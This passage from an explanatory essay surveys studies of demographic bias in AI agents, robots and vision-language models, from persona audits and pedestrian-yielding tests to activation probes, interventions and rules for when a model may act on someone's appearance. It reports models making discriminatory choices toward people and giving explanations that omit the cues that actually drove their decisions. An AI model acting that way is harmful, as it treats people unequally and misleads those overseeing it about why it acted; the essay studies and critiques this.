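where $r_g$ is the share of personas in group $g$ that chose it. DPD stands for demographic parity difference. If all 20 non-binary personas make their own name tags and only 8 of the 20 male personas do, the gap between those two groups is 60 percentage points.

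The study found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap, across all 17 areas of daily life in the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their time. For example, only 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while everyone in the other ideological groups did. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, and all of them walked to a quieter, more distant restroom rather than use the crowded one nearby. In 48.6% of the cases, every persona in at least one group made the same choice, even though the personas had different personalities.

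These 506 cases do not show how common such gaps are, because the researchers were searching for them. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and when a scenario showed no significant gap, the model could write a new one up to three times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of a false positive, four independent attempts would produce at least one false positive in up to $1-0.95^4\approx 18.5\%$ of combinations, or about 149 out of 804. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 506 cases, but it could explain some.

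When 306 of the scenarios were repeated on other models, the groups' choices followed the same relative order in 92.8% of cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% with Qwen3.8-Max. This strengthens the results by showing that the models share the associations. It doesn't show that the associations would appear in other scenarios, because the personas and scenarios were the same each time.

In one case, when a stranger came to the front door, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren. This case varied the resident's gender and kept the stranger the same. The entrance assistant, by contrast, acts for the same manager every day and encounters different strangers.

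This difference limits what the atlas can show about discrimination against visitors. A model told to play a cautious woman may draw on a stereotype about how women behave, but that isn't evidence that it would treat a woman outside the door differently. The possible harms also differ. An agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal arrangements might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving her without a written record if something goes wrong. She can tell her own agent to book online next time, an option a visitor at the entrance doesn't have.

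Users may not object to every stereotype. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved review. One participant complained that the doorbell case made women look frightened, but another thought the siren was what a woman would choose.

The atlas is still relevant to personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can make purchases and send messages for their users. These agents may infer a user's traits rather than receive a written persona. Because they take many steps in a row, small differences could compound.

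### When should a car stop for a pedestrian?

Another benchmark, from *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), tests choices about strangers using visual cues. VLMs predict whether a car should yield to a pedestrian. Qwen2.5-VL predicted yielding for 7% of pedestrians with "fair white" skin, 6% of those with "brown" skin and none of those with "dark" skin.

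Some models yielded at very different rates to particular ethnic groups. LLaVA-NeXT yielded only about 1% of the time overall, even when it had predicted that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car would need to stop, but it yielded 50% of the time to pedestrians in the "Indian" group. If both figures come from the same pictures, that group can make up at most about 2% of them, because yielding to half of that 2% would account for the entire overall rate. The 50% may therefore be based on very few people. SPHINX also yielded unusually often to "Indian" pedestrians, and Qwen3-VL to "Hispanic" ones, so the ranking of groups was not the same for every model.

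The researchers excluded GPT-4o because it refused to name the pedestrians' gender, ethnicity and other traits. This is a serious gap, because an audit that relies on a model's own labels will leave out the models that refuse to give them, and those are the models whose treatment of different groups is hardest to see.

The models yield too rarely to be good drivers, whatever the pedestrian looks like. This also makes the skin-tone figures hard to apply to a real car, which would have other systems for detecting people and stopping. But the test is one of the few that connect a picture of a stranger with a choice that would affect that person's safety.

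### From choosing an action to carrying it out

None of these models carried out the action it chose. GPT-4 did not contact the police about the person with the papers, and GPT-5.4 did not set off a siren. The next step would be for a model to carry out its choice through a tool call.

No published experiment seems to compare the tool calls an agent executes after seeing different people through a camera. The closest tests, such as *AgentFairBench*, use names in text instead of pictures.

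The action a model chooses in writing may differ from the one it would take as an agent. In the home-surveillance study, the model had to answer yes or no from a few frames. An agent with tools could ask the visitor a question, check the calendar or wait for another frame before deciding. These steps might correct a first impression, but the agent might also apply them unequally, for example by checking the calendar for some visitors and simply opening the door for others.

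### Robots that choose from descriptions

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested how two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, would choose a robot's behaviour towards different people. Both models are now long out of date. The study identified people by written labels such as "Muslim", "blind" and "wheelchair user", and no physical robot carried out the models' choices.

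The researchers used a method from robotics in which the model computes a probability for each available action, and the robot takes the most probable one:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}P(a\mid\text{prompt}).$$

In one task, the prompt described a security patrol judging a person's risk, and the set of available actions, $A$, contained "LOW", "MEDIUM" and "HIGH". Mistral gave "HIGH" a probability of at least 0.7 for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. GPT-3.5 gave it a probability near zero for almost everyone, but about 0.5 for Iraqis. When asked to choose the robot's facial expression, Mistral chose disgust for Muslim, Jewish, Christian and Iraqi people, and GPT-3.5 chose sadness for people who were blind or paralysed.

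Not all of the differences put minorities at a disadvantage. In a rescue task, GPT-3.5 gave low priority to White and able-bodied people. As in the dispatch audit, the direction of the difference depends on the situation.

Some of Mistral's apparent judgements were also weak. In a task about whether to trust someone in a factory, the probability of "LOW" was about 0.35 for almost every group, close to the one in three expected if the model had no preference. The robot would still take the most probable option each time, so a tiny change in probability could change what it does. In the earlier example, a larger change had no effect, because the assistant opens the door at both 0.95 and 0.80.

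Labels can also have effects that pictures would not. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for someone described as a "Gypsy" but not for someone described as "Romani", although both words refer to the same people, many of whom consider "Gypsy" a slur. A camera supplies neither word, so the study is most relevant to robots that receive a written summary from a separate vision system, where the wording could change the action.

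### Robots that see faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known robot experiment with face images. It tested a robot-arm control method that used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The experiments were virtual, though researchers had already used methods of this kind on physical robots.

A simulated robot had to put blocks with photographs of faces on them into a box. It was given 62 commands, including "pack the doctor in the brown box", according to Technology Networks' *Widely Used AI Model Makes Robots Racist and Sexist*. The robot chose women as doctors less often than men. In one trial, when told to pack "the criminal block", it first picked up a block with a Black man's face and then one with a White man's, though neither photograph contained any sign of a crime.

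Nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, but the robot had no way to refuse a command to find one. Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot that never moved would have done better on this test. The experiment therefore shows that a stereotype in an image model can affect a robot's movements, but not that a robot will act on someone's identity when its task has nothing to do with identity.

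The robot also placed some groups' blocks in the box more often than others'. On a poster about the study, Hundt lists the four largest differences, which were between Black women and Asian, White, Latino and Black men. Such differences could matter even when no person is present. In the poster's example, if a warehouse robot often fails to pick up products with Black women's faces on the packaging, workers have to handle them by hand, and the products may cost more as a result.

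Tests of newer robot models provide little evidence about identity. *HABIT* (2026) is a dataset for training robots to work near people, such as by serving a table or packing boxes. Its researchers trained π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movement, once on the original recordings and once on recordings with blurred faces. They tested each version 20 times on each of six tasks. The robot succeeded in 91 of 120 trials after training with visible faces and in 95 after training with blurred ones. The results differed by at most one trial on each task.

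This is useful contrary evidence, because it suggests that the model relied on posture, arm movements and the objects in the workspace rather than on faces. But blurring a face leaves a headscarf, a wheelchair and the skin on a person's hands visible. *HABIT* also wasn't designed to test whether the robot treated people differently, and its results don't compare them, so the robot could have succeeded more often with some people than with others.

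Other research on "visual bias" in robots does not concern people's appearance. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), for example, studies robots that handle objects in scenes that contain geometric shapes and a yellow box but no people.

### How much direct evidence is there?

There is almost no direct evidence about agents that see a person and then act on that person. The home-surveillance study used real people's appearance but measured only recommendations. The driving benchmark measured only predicted choices. In the 2022 robot study, the robot did act, but only in simulation and on blocks with faces on them. None of the three studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

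The stronger evidence about recent models comes from text, especially the dispatch audit. Its results give good reason to expect that identity cues can change a model's choice in ambiguous situations, but also show why the direction of the change shouldn't be assumed. Whether a photograph of a turban would have the same effect as the word "turban" remains untested in that setting. For now, a manager who wants to know how the entrance assistant treats visitors would have to test that assistant with its own camera and controls.

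## Is the inferred identity the cause of the difference?

A counterfactual pair can show that a headscarf changes what the entrance assistant does, but not that the assistant took the visitor for a Muslim and treated her differently for that reason. The assistant may have reacted to covered hair alone, or the scarf may have darkened the picture or hidden the hair that the assistant was comparing with the photograph on her pass. Any of these could produce the same flip rate. Even the face edits by Chen and colleagues, which keep clothing, pose and background constant, change skin brightness along with apparent race.

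The remedy depends on the route. A better camera might solve a problem with brightness, and an instruction to ignore religion would not.

The editing software could also cause the difference. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to remove one object from each of 500 photographs and, to check for the editor's own effect, had it reproduce the same photographs with nothing removed. When Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first, removing an object flipped 9.4% of its answers and reproduction alone flipped 3.6%. When it reasoned first, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. The objects did affect the answers, but an auditor who skipped the check would have overestimated how much. The manager could run the same check by having the editor redraw the uncovered woman without adding a scarf.

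A study of a text-only model shows how bias might grow without any inference about identity. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and inoffensive. Alignment reduced bias when the prompts were explicitly about race. But when "black" could mean a race or a colour, the aligned model was more likely to associate the word with guilt and weapons. The paper attributes this to the aligned model treating the word as a colour. If that is right, the association became stronger as the model became less likely to recognise that race was involved.

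Researchers have three main ways to investigate what happens between the cue and the decision. They can use a probe to read a trait from the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing an input. They can intervene on the activations and check whether the decision changes. They can also compare the reasons the model gives with the measured effect of the cue.

### Reading a trait from the activations

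To build a probe, researchers show the model pictures whose correct label they know and record the activations at one layer. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from these activations. For an activation vector $h$, a typical probe computes

$$P(\text{female}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, the layer contains information about gender in a form that later layers could use.

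The findings of Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a model can encode evidence without using it, so a probe that detects a trait doesn't show that the model acts on that trait. An accurate probe may also have detected something correlated with the trait instead of the trait itself. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity on text models and looked up which words were closest to each probe's direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the words closest to the "Asian" probe included "Asian" and "Chinese". Those closest to the "Black" probe were mostly fragments of computer code and unrelated words, so it is hard to know what that probe had detected.

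Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used a method that needs no training. They converted each image token into a form that they could compare with words, and found the 20 nearest words in a list of 21 female terms and 21 male ones. The token's score is

$$\text{LALS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. LALS stands for Latent Association Leaning Score. A token with 15 female and 5 male neighbours scores (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly either way.

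LALS passed some sensible checks. Pictures without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal. An ordinary probe, which was 94.5% to 97% accurate when gender was visible, correlated moderately with LALS on ambiguous pictures (0.52).

### A female association that disappears

Marin-Llobet and colleagues applied LALS to pictures in which nobody could tell the person's gender, such as a faceless figure arranging flowers. An image generator made 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and InternVL2.5-8B.

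When asked what the person was doing, the models other than LLaVA almost never mentioned a gender. When told to guess, they mostly said "male". They called the hairdresser male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Make-up artist was the only occupation for which all four models said "female" most of the time.

Yet the image tokens for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers. This leaning weakened sharply towards the last layer, while the male leaning for firefighters and construction workers persisted. The female leaning also weakened, though less, in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training, so instruction training probably increased the decline rather than causing it.

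"Suppress" may be too strong a word. An image token's contents at a given layer can affect the answer only through later layers, so its contents at the last layer don't affect what the model writes. The model may have used or discarded the gender information well before that layer.

It is also doubtful that the models had inferred anyone's gender. Nurses' female scores more than doubled when their scrubs were pink rather than blue, and construction workers' male scores roughly halved when they wore a pink hat. Those scores could reflect an association between pink and women, without the models inferring anything about the person in the picture. The result is still a warning to auditors, because a model's neutral descriptions may conceal associations that affect other tasks.

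### Removing the trait and watching the answer

In an intervention, researchers record the model's normal answer to an input, then run the model again on the same input while altering some of its activations. If the answer changes, those activations influence it. A good experiment also tests a random change of the same size, because disrupting a model can change its answer regardless of what the altered activations represent.

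Marin-Llobet and colleagues did this with Qwen2-VL. They calculated a "gender direction" $d$, a vector of length 1 pointing from the average male word to the average female word. At layer 16, they removed this direction from the activations $h$ of every image token:

$$h'=h-(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

The new vector has no component along $d$ and is otherwise the same. The model was shown 20 pictures per occupation and asked to guess the person's gender.

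| Occupation | "Female" before | "Female" after | Net change in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% | 7 of 20 |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% | 4 of 20 |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% | 3 of 20 |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% | 2 of 20 |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% | none |

Apart from the result for nurses, these changes are individually too small to mean much. The reverse test is more convincing. When the researchers added a female direction at the middle layers, Qwen2-VL's share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, and LLaVA's reached about 97%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

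So the models' representations of gender influence their answers to a question about gender, as expected. It is harder to tell whether these representations also influence decisions that should not depend on gender, such as whom to interview or when to open a door. An experimenter could test this by removing the same direction while the model recommends salaries for the people in Chen and colleagues' edited portraits. If this closed the salary gap between men and women, and removing a random direction did not, the model's representation of gender would be a cause of the gap.

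### One attention head and the female doctors

The closest thing to such a test used an image encoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had CLIP sort 25,416 photographs into 42 occupations. Gender was not part of the task, but CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors.

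CLIP's encoder has 384 attention heads, small components that each combine information from different parts of the picture. The researchers selected four heads whose output was close to phrases such as "female person". They then replaced each selected head's output with its average over all the pictures, which removes whatever the head contributes about a particular person.

They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in the same occupation receive the same mix of labels, and rises towards 1 as the labels diverge:

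$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from what equal treatment would produce, $N$ is the number of pictures, $G$ is the number of gender groups and $K$ is the number of labels. Neutralising the four heads reduced the average V from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381.

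The overall reduction was only 5%, but the share of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of that improvement. This is good evidence that something close to perceived gender was causing the errors. But the photographs were uncontrolled, so the head may respond partly to hair or clothing.

The comparison with random heads also makes the result look stronger than it is. The researchers chose the four heads by trying 2,400 combinations of cut-off values and keeping the one that reduced bias most on the same pictures without lowering accuracy. The random heads were not selected this way. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so the heads had partly been making the model more likely to label pictures "nurse", whether or not that was correct.

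The method failed for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and neutralising three attention heads associated with age slightly widened the gap. CLIP may encode age in many more heads, or the method may have selected the wrong ones.

It is uncertain how far the result for gender applies to VLMs, because some VLMs with a CLIP encoder don't use all of its layers. LLaVA-1.5, for example, takes its image features from the second-to-last layer, so a head in the last layer would not affect its answers.

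### Swapping activations between two runs

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a gender effect passes through each layer of a model. They tested eight models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and InternVL3.5, mostly with 500 photographs from each of two collections. They asked questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?", then changed the gender in the question while keeping the same photograph. The gender cue they varied was therefore a word in the question.

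The method is a form of mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a chosen step and a part that goes around it. Let $Y(t,m)$ be the model's score for "yes" when the question has wording $t$ and the chosen layer has the activations from wording $m$. Wording 0 names the person's actual gender and wording 1 the opposite one. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{through the layer}}+\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{around it}}.$$

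To estimate the middle term, the researchers ran the model with the wrong gender in the question and blended in activations from the run with the correct gender. They averaged each effect over the photographs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on one collection, the total effect was −0.116. The part attributed to the first language layer was −0.038 (33%), and to the last, −0.076 (65%).

These numbers are hard to interpret as bias. A negative total means the model outputs "yes" less often when the question names the wrong gender, which is what an accurate model should do. InternVL3.5 had one of the most negative totals (−4.94), perhaps because it is good at recognising men and women. The high share for the last layer is also unsurprising, since the answer is nearly complete by then.

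Zhao and colleagues attribute about a third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's effect to layers of its image encoder, which looks like an error. That encoder takes the photograph but not the question as input, so its activations should be identical in both runs, and swapping them should change nothing. InstructBLIP's image layers did show effects close to zero.

When the researchers estimated the indirect effect without forcing any activations, it was about zero. They conclude that their method shows where a forced replacement changes the output, but not how bias arises in ordinary use. They also weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time. The layers with the largest measured effects were not reliably the ones where weakening changed the bias score most (a correlation of 0.33), so the measured effects are an unreliable guide to which layers to edit to reduce bias. The study therefore provides little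 evidence about whether a person's appearance affects a model's decisions through perceived gender.

### Comparing reasons with effects

Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside auditors. But anyone who can query a model can compare the reasons it gives for its answers with its behaviour.

Arcuschin and colleagues automated this comparison for text. Their system works in four steps:

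1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of every application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes it.
3. The model being tested decides on both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the flips go mostly one way. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of attributes grows.
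4. The system looks at the cases in which the decision flipped, and drops the attribute if the model gave it as a reason in more than 30% of them.

The remaining factors change decisions but mostly go unmentioned. To test the system, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased, either secretly or openly. The system detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

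Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, assessed 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description. Five of the seven favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points without giving gender as a reason. Five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black, by similar amounts. In loan decisions, the unmentioned advantage for women was smaller, at 1.5 to 2.8 points. Across all the tasks, no unmentioned gender or race effect favoured men or the majority group.

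These results bear on the causal question because the system signalled gender in several ways. Some versions changed "He/him" to "She/her", others changed "Neil" to "Neila", and others added a phrase such as "male Director". A model might react to "Neila" because the name is unusual, but four versions of the gender test moved Claude Sonnet 4's decisions in the same direction, and gender is what they have in common. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that internal representations of demographic traits caused similar biases in hiring. The manager could likewise test several cues, such as a headscarf, a pendant with Arabic script and a visitor's pass from a mosque. If all three led to more checks, religion would be a better explanation than covered hair.

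A model's mention of a trait doesn't prove that the trait affected its response. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes described demographic details as irrelevant. Those details might still have influenced the decision, and only comparing the paired versions can show whether they did.

### Do models admit to using appearance?

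In the closest test with photographs of people, Balasubramanian and colleagues asked 12 VLMs about celebrities' hair colour. Eleven never gave gender as a reason for their answer, and QVQ-72B did so in 1% of cases. When the same models classified birds as land birds or water birds, they gave the background as a reason in 41% to 94% of cases.

The researchers suggest that models report using a cue when using it seems reasonable. A lake is a sensible clue that a bird is a water bird, but gender is a poor reason for calling someone blond.

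Gender may have influenced the models' answers less than the background did, which would be a less troubling explanation for part of the contrast. Accuracy on the birds was between 7 and 64 percentage points higher when the background matched the bird. Accuracy on the celebrities was at most 10 points higher when hair colour fitted the gender pattern, and for one model it was 4 points lower. If gender hardly influenced an answer, an explanation that left it out was accurate. The two sets of celebrities also contained different people, so some of the gap in accuracy between them may come from photographs in which hair colour was harder to judge.

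A better test would measure how much each cue matters and check whether explanations mention the important ones more often. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* does this for objects, with eight open VLMs. It measures the effect of removing an object, such as a backpack, by the change in the model's probabilities:

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|p_k^{\text{before}}-p_k^{\text{after}}\right|.$$

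The researchers then calculated the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. A correlation of zero would mean that explanations mention influential and unimportant objects equally often. On two sets of questions, the average correlations were 0.20 and 0.13 when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. All four are weak, and reasoning written before the answer was a poorer guide to which objects influenced it than explanations written afterwards.

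*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why such reasoning can mislead. The 18 VLMs tested often settled on an answer early, and further reasoning tended to reinforce it. Models trained to reason were better at correcting themselves and mentioned misleading cues more often. However, their long explanations could appear to rely on the image when the answer had followed a hint in the text.

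Asking a model to disclose its cues may not help much either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the evidence and acknowledge any hints before answering. On 40 scenes with misleading marks and text, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither cue fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues in 39. An entrance assistant with the same instruction might write that it noticed the headscarf and still ask for identification.

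### Which traits researchers have looked for inside models

Most of this research concerns gender, and some covers race. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) measured gender and race bias at successive layers of VLMs and found that fairness was highest in the middle layers and unstable over the last ten. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) looked for components related to gender, race and age. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations into features people can often interpret.

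Such features can be less specific than their labels imply. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found a "Black" feature in text models reading hospital notes that was active on references to African-American patients, but also on mentions of prison, gunshot wounds and cocaine. If amplifying this feature made a model more likely to predict that a patient would be belligerent, the cause could be race or the feature's associations with crime.

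There seems to be almost no comparable work on religion, disability or sexual orientation. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that LALS would work for any trait with two opposing word lists. But religion doesn't divide neatly into two, and a list for disability might pick up words about illness or old age.

A headscarf also raises a problem that a face does not, because the model has to represent the cloth to describe the picture, and its representations of the cloth and of Islam probably overlap. Removing a "Muslim" direction might therefore remove the scarf as well. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to check that the altered model could still say what the visitor was wearing but could no longer link it to a religion. If the model then opened the door as readily as it did for the woman without a scarf, inferred religion would be the likely cause of the original difference.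 If it still asked the visitor in the scarf for identification, the cause could be the scarf itself, or information about religion that the edit had failed to remove.

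## When may a model act on what it sees about a person?

Even if we knew exactly why the entrance assistant asked the woman in the headscarf for identification, we would still have to decide whether it should have. That depends on what a model may do with what it sees. The simplest rules give bad results. For example, an assistant that ignored disability altogether would send a wheelchair user to the stairs.

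Most positions on the question amount to one of five rules, or a mixture of them:

1. Don't look. The model never perceives the trait, because someone removes the cue before the image reaches it.
2. Don't classify. The model perceives the cue but never infers a group from it, so it registers a scarf and not a Muslim.
3. Don't act on the group. The model may infer a group, but the inference never changes an action.
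4. Use it only to serve. The model may act on the trait only when it is relevant to the task and acting on it serves the person.
5. Ask first. The model acts on the trait only after asking the person.

"Don't act on the group" needs a more exact statement, because it is easy to confuse with the test that uses counterfactual pairs. Let $c$ be the visual cue, $g$ the group the model infers, $x$ everything else in the input and $a$ the action. The rule requires

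$$P(a\mid x,c,g)=P(a\mid x,c,g')$$

for any two groups $g$ and $g'$. The pair test checks whether $P(a\mid x,c)=P(a\mid x,c')$, where $c'$ is a different cue. An assistant that offers a step-free route because wheels can't climb steps obeys the rule, but its action still changes between the two pictures.

| Rule | Woman in a headscarf at the door | Wheelchair user at the door | Describing a stranger to a blind user | Medical photograph |
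|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look | The scarf can't count against her | No offer of a step-free route | No useful description | The model may misread a rash |
| Don't classify | The scarf itself could still count against her | Offer | Clothes and skin tone, but no religion or race | Skin tone, but no race |
| Don't act on the group | The scarf itself could still count against her | Offer | Depends on whether naming a group is an action | Skin tone, but no race |
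| Use it only to serve | No extra checks | Offer | Serves the user, but perhaps not the stranger | Skin tone |
| Ask first | No action on her religion unless she raises it or agrees | The offer is itself a question | Often impossible | Possible if the patient is present |

### The rules at the entrance

The manager could follow the "don't look" rule by replacing the camera with a card reader. The scarf then couldn't affect the assistant's decision, whatever associations the model has learned, and nobody would have to examine the model's activations to be sure. None of the other rules offers that guarantee. But the model could still infer a visitor's group from her accent or the name on her pass. The assistant could also no longer compare her face with the photograph on the pass.

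"Don't classify" does not fully separate seeing from stereotyping. A model could follow the rule and still ask someone for identification because it has linked covered hair with extra checks, without inferring anything about religion. The rule also prevents some considerate behaviour. If the manager told the model to have visitors take off their hats for a badge photograph, a model that registered only cloth would ask a Sikh man to remove his turban as readily as it would ask another man to remove a baseball cap. To make an exception, it would have to recognise that the turban is probably religious.

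The rule "Don't act on the group" fails the Sikh man too, because it would let the model infer his religion but not use it. The rule also needs a broad definition of "action". If writing "Muslim" in the visitor register doesn't count as an action, the model can follow the rule and still pass its guess to another program that acts on it.

The rule "use it only to serve" has to specify who decides what serves someone. An assistant could call an escort for every blind visitor, believing this helps, and prevent a blind woman who has worked in the building for years from walking to her own desk. The rule also has to specify whom the action must serve. Extra checks on the woman in the headscarf might reassure the manager, but they would not benefit the woman.

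Asking first avoids many of these mistakes, but a question can also treat people differently because of how they look, as when an assistant asks only women in headscarves whether they are Muslim. It is better to ask everyone the same question. Suppose 1,000 people visit a venue in a month and 40 need a step-free route, of whom 10 use wheelchairs and 30 have a bad heart, a sprained ankle or some other problem that doesn't show. An assistant that offers the route only when it sees a wheelchair reaches 10 of the 40. A question on the booking form could reach all 40, and would take the other 960 visitors a few seconds each to answer.

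Asking people doesn't work in a fire, when the assistant has to direct them immediately, or with people in the background of a photograph, who aren't there to answer. Some visitors won't want to tell a machine about a medical condition, so the assistant should ask about the route rather than the condition.

### Visible needs and supposed groups

Much of the disagreement over these rules comes from confusing a response to a person's visible need with a response to the group the model assumes they belong to. A useful test is whether the response would still make sense if the guess about the group were wrong.

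A man with a broken leg may use a wheelchair for six weeks without thinking of himself as disabled, but the step-free route is still right for him. It is also right for someone pushing an empty wheelchair to a friend upstairs. A model can recommend this route because wheelchairs can't easily go up steps, without assuming anything about disabled people as a group.

Suppose the assistant recommends a nearby halal restaurant to the woman in the headscarf. The recommendation depends on two uncertain inferences, one from her headscarf to her religion and another from her religion to what she eats. The first is wrong if she wears the scarf because chemotherapy made her hair fall out, and the second is wrong if she is a Muslim who doesn't limit herself to halal food.

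A bad restaurant tip does little harm, much less than a call to security, and a thoughtful human host might do the same. But a host can notice an awkward reaction and stop, whereas the assistant may repeat its guess to every woman who covers her hair. It could instead show everyone a list that marks halal, kosher and vegetarian places, so that a woman who wants halal food can find it without the assistant having to guess.

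Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right, $b$ the benefit to the person if it is, and $h$ the harm if it isn't. Acting on the guess helps on average only if

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,h,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{h}{b+h}.$$

If a wrong guess does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be more than 75% sure before it acts. No level of confidence justifies an extra identity check based on a guess about the visitor's religion, because even a correct guess does nothing for her ($b = 0$).

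An assistant can also misread a visible need. A person with a hearing aid, for example, may not want others to speak louder. This is a reason for the assistant to offer help rather than decide for the person. It can ask whether a visitor would like the step-free route and keep the other entrance open.

Skin tone matters when a model reads a medical photograph, because inflamed skin that looks red on a light-skinned patient may look purple, brown or grey on a dark-skinned one. A model that ignores skin tone is likely to miss some inflammation. The model doesn't need the patient's race, which is a poor guide to the colour of a particular patch of skin.

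Kidney medicine shows what can go wrong when a group label replaces a measurement. A widely used formula from 2009 estimated kidney function from a blood test, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised a result of 55 to about 64, putting the patient above 60, the level below which doctors usually suspect chronic kidney disease. A new version in 2021 dropped race. Ancestry does affect the risk of some conditions, such as sickle cell disease, but a doctor can ask about family history instead of judging it from a face.

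### Should models be blind to difference?

The main argument for barring models from acting on a person's apparent identity is that people can't trust how models will use it. Outsiders can't reliably tell why a model treated someone as it did, its explanations often omit the cue that mattered, and its errors go in different directions in different situations. If a model may use identity "when relevant," nobody can supervise how it decides what is relevant. A ban is also easier to state and for a visitor to understand.

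Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that research on fair algorithms has conventionally taken a colour-blind view, in which fairness means treating every group alike, and that this is wrong in many important settings. In one of their examples, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men and not women, so a model that treated the two groups alike would get the law wrong. In another, calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, and a model that treated these groups alike would underestimate that harm.

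They built a benchmark of eight scenarios and 16,000 questions to test whether language models recognise such differences, and ran it on ten models. They found that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness, so a model can score well on tests of equal treatment and still lack it. Existing methods for reducing bias can weaken difference awareness.

The paper also separates three kinds of benchmark, according to whether they test facts, values or associations. The distinction is useful at the entrance. It is a fact that a wheelchair can't climb stairs. The view that the building should exempt turbans from its hat rule is a value, and people can reasonably disagree about who should set it. The idea that women in headscarves often eat halal food is an association, which may be true on average and still be a bad reason to treat one woman differently.

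Ignoring people's appearance is itself a value choice, because it favours people for whom the standard arrangement already works, such as visitors who can climb the stairs and whose religion doesn't require them to cover their heads. Supporters of this approach can argue that a company shouldn't quietly build values into a model used by millions of people, but that objection applies to their approach too.

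A more serious objection is that the argument for difference awareness doesn't carry over easily from text to images. When a question names the group, the model only has to decide whether the difference matters, but with a photograph it must first guess who belongs to the group. For example, a model can state that conscription applies only to men without judging from someone's face whether that person has to register. So the case for difference awareness is strong when people have stated their identity or the need itself is visible, and considerably weaker when the model has guessed their identity.

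That favours a mixed rule for an assistant that deals with strangers. It can offer help when it sees a need, give everyone the information that only some people want, and avoid basing decisions on the groups it infers people belong to. Even this rule needs an exception for cases like the turban. The manager could have the assistant tell every visitor that they may keep a head covering on for religious or medical reasons.

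### Describing people to blind users

Describing a person's appearance differs from making a decision based on it because the user decides what to do with the description. The Be My Eyes tests of GPT-4V showed that withholding these descriptions leaves blind users without information that sighted people get at a glance.

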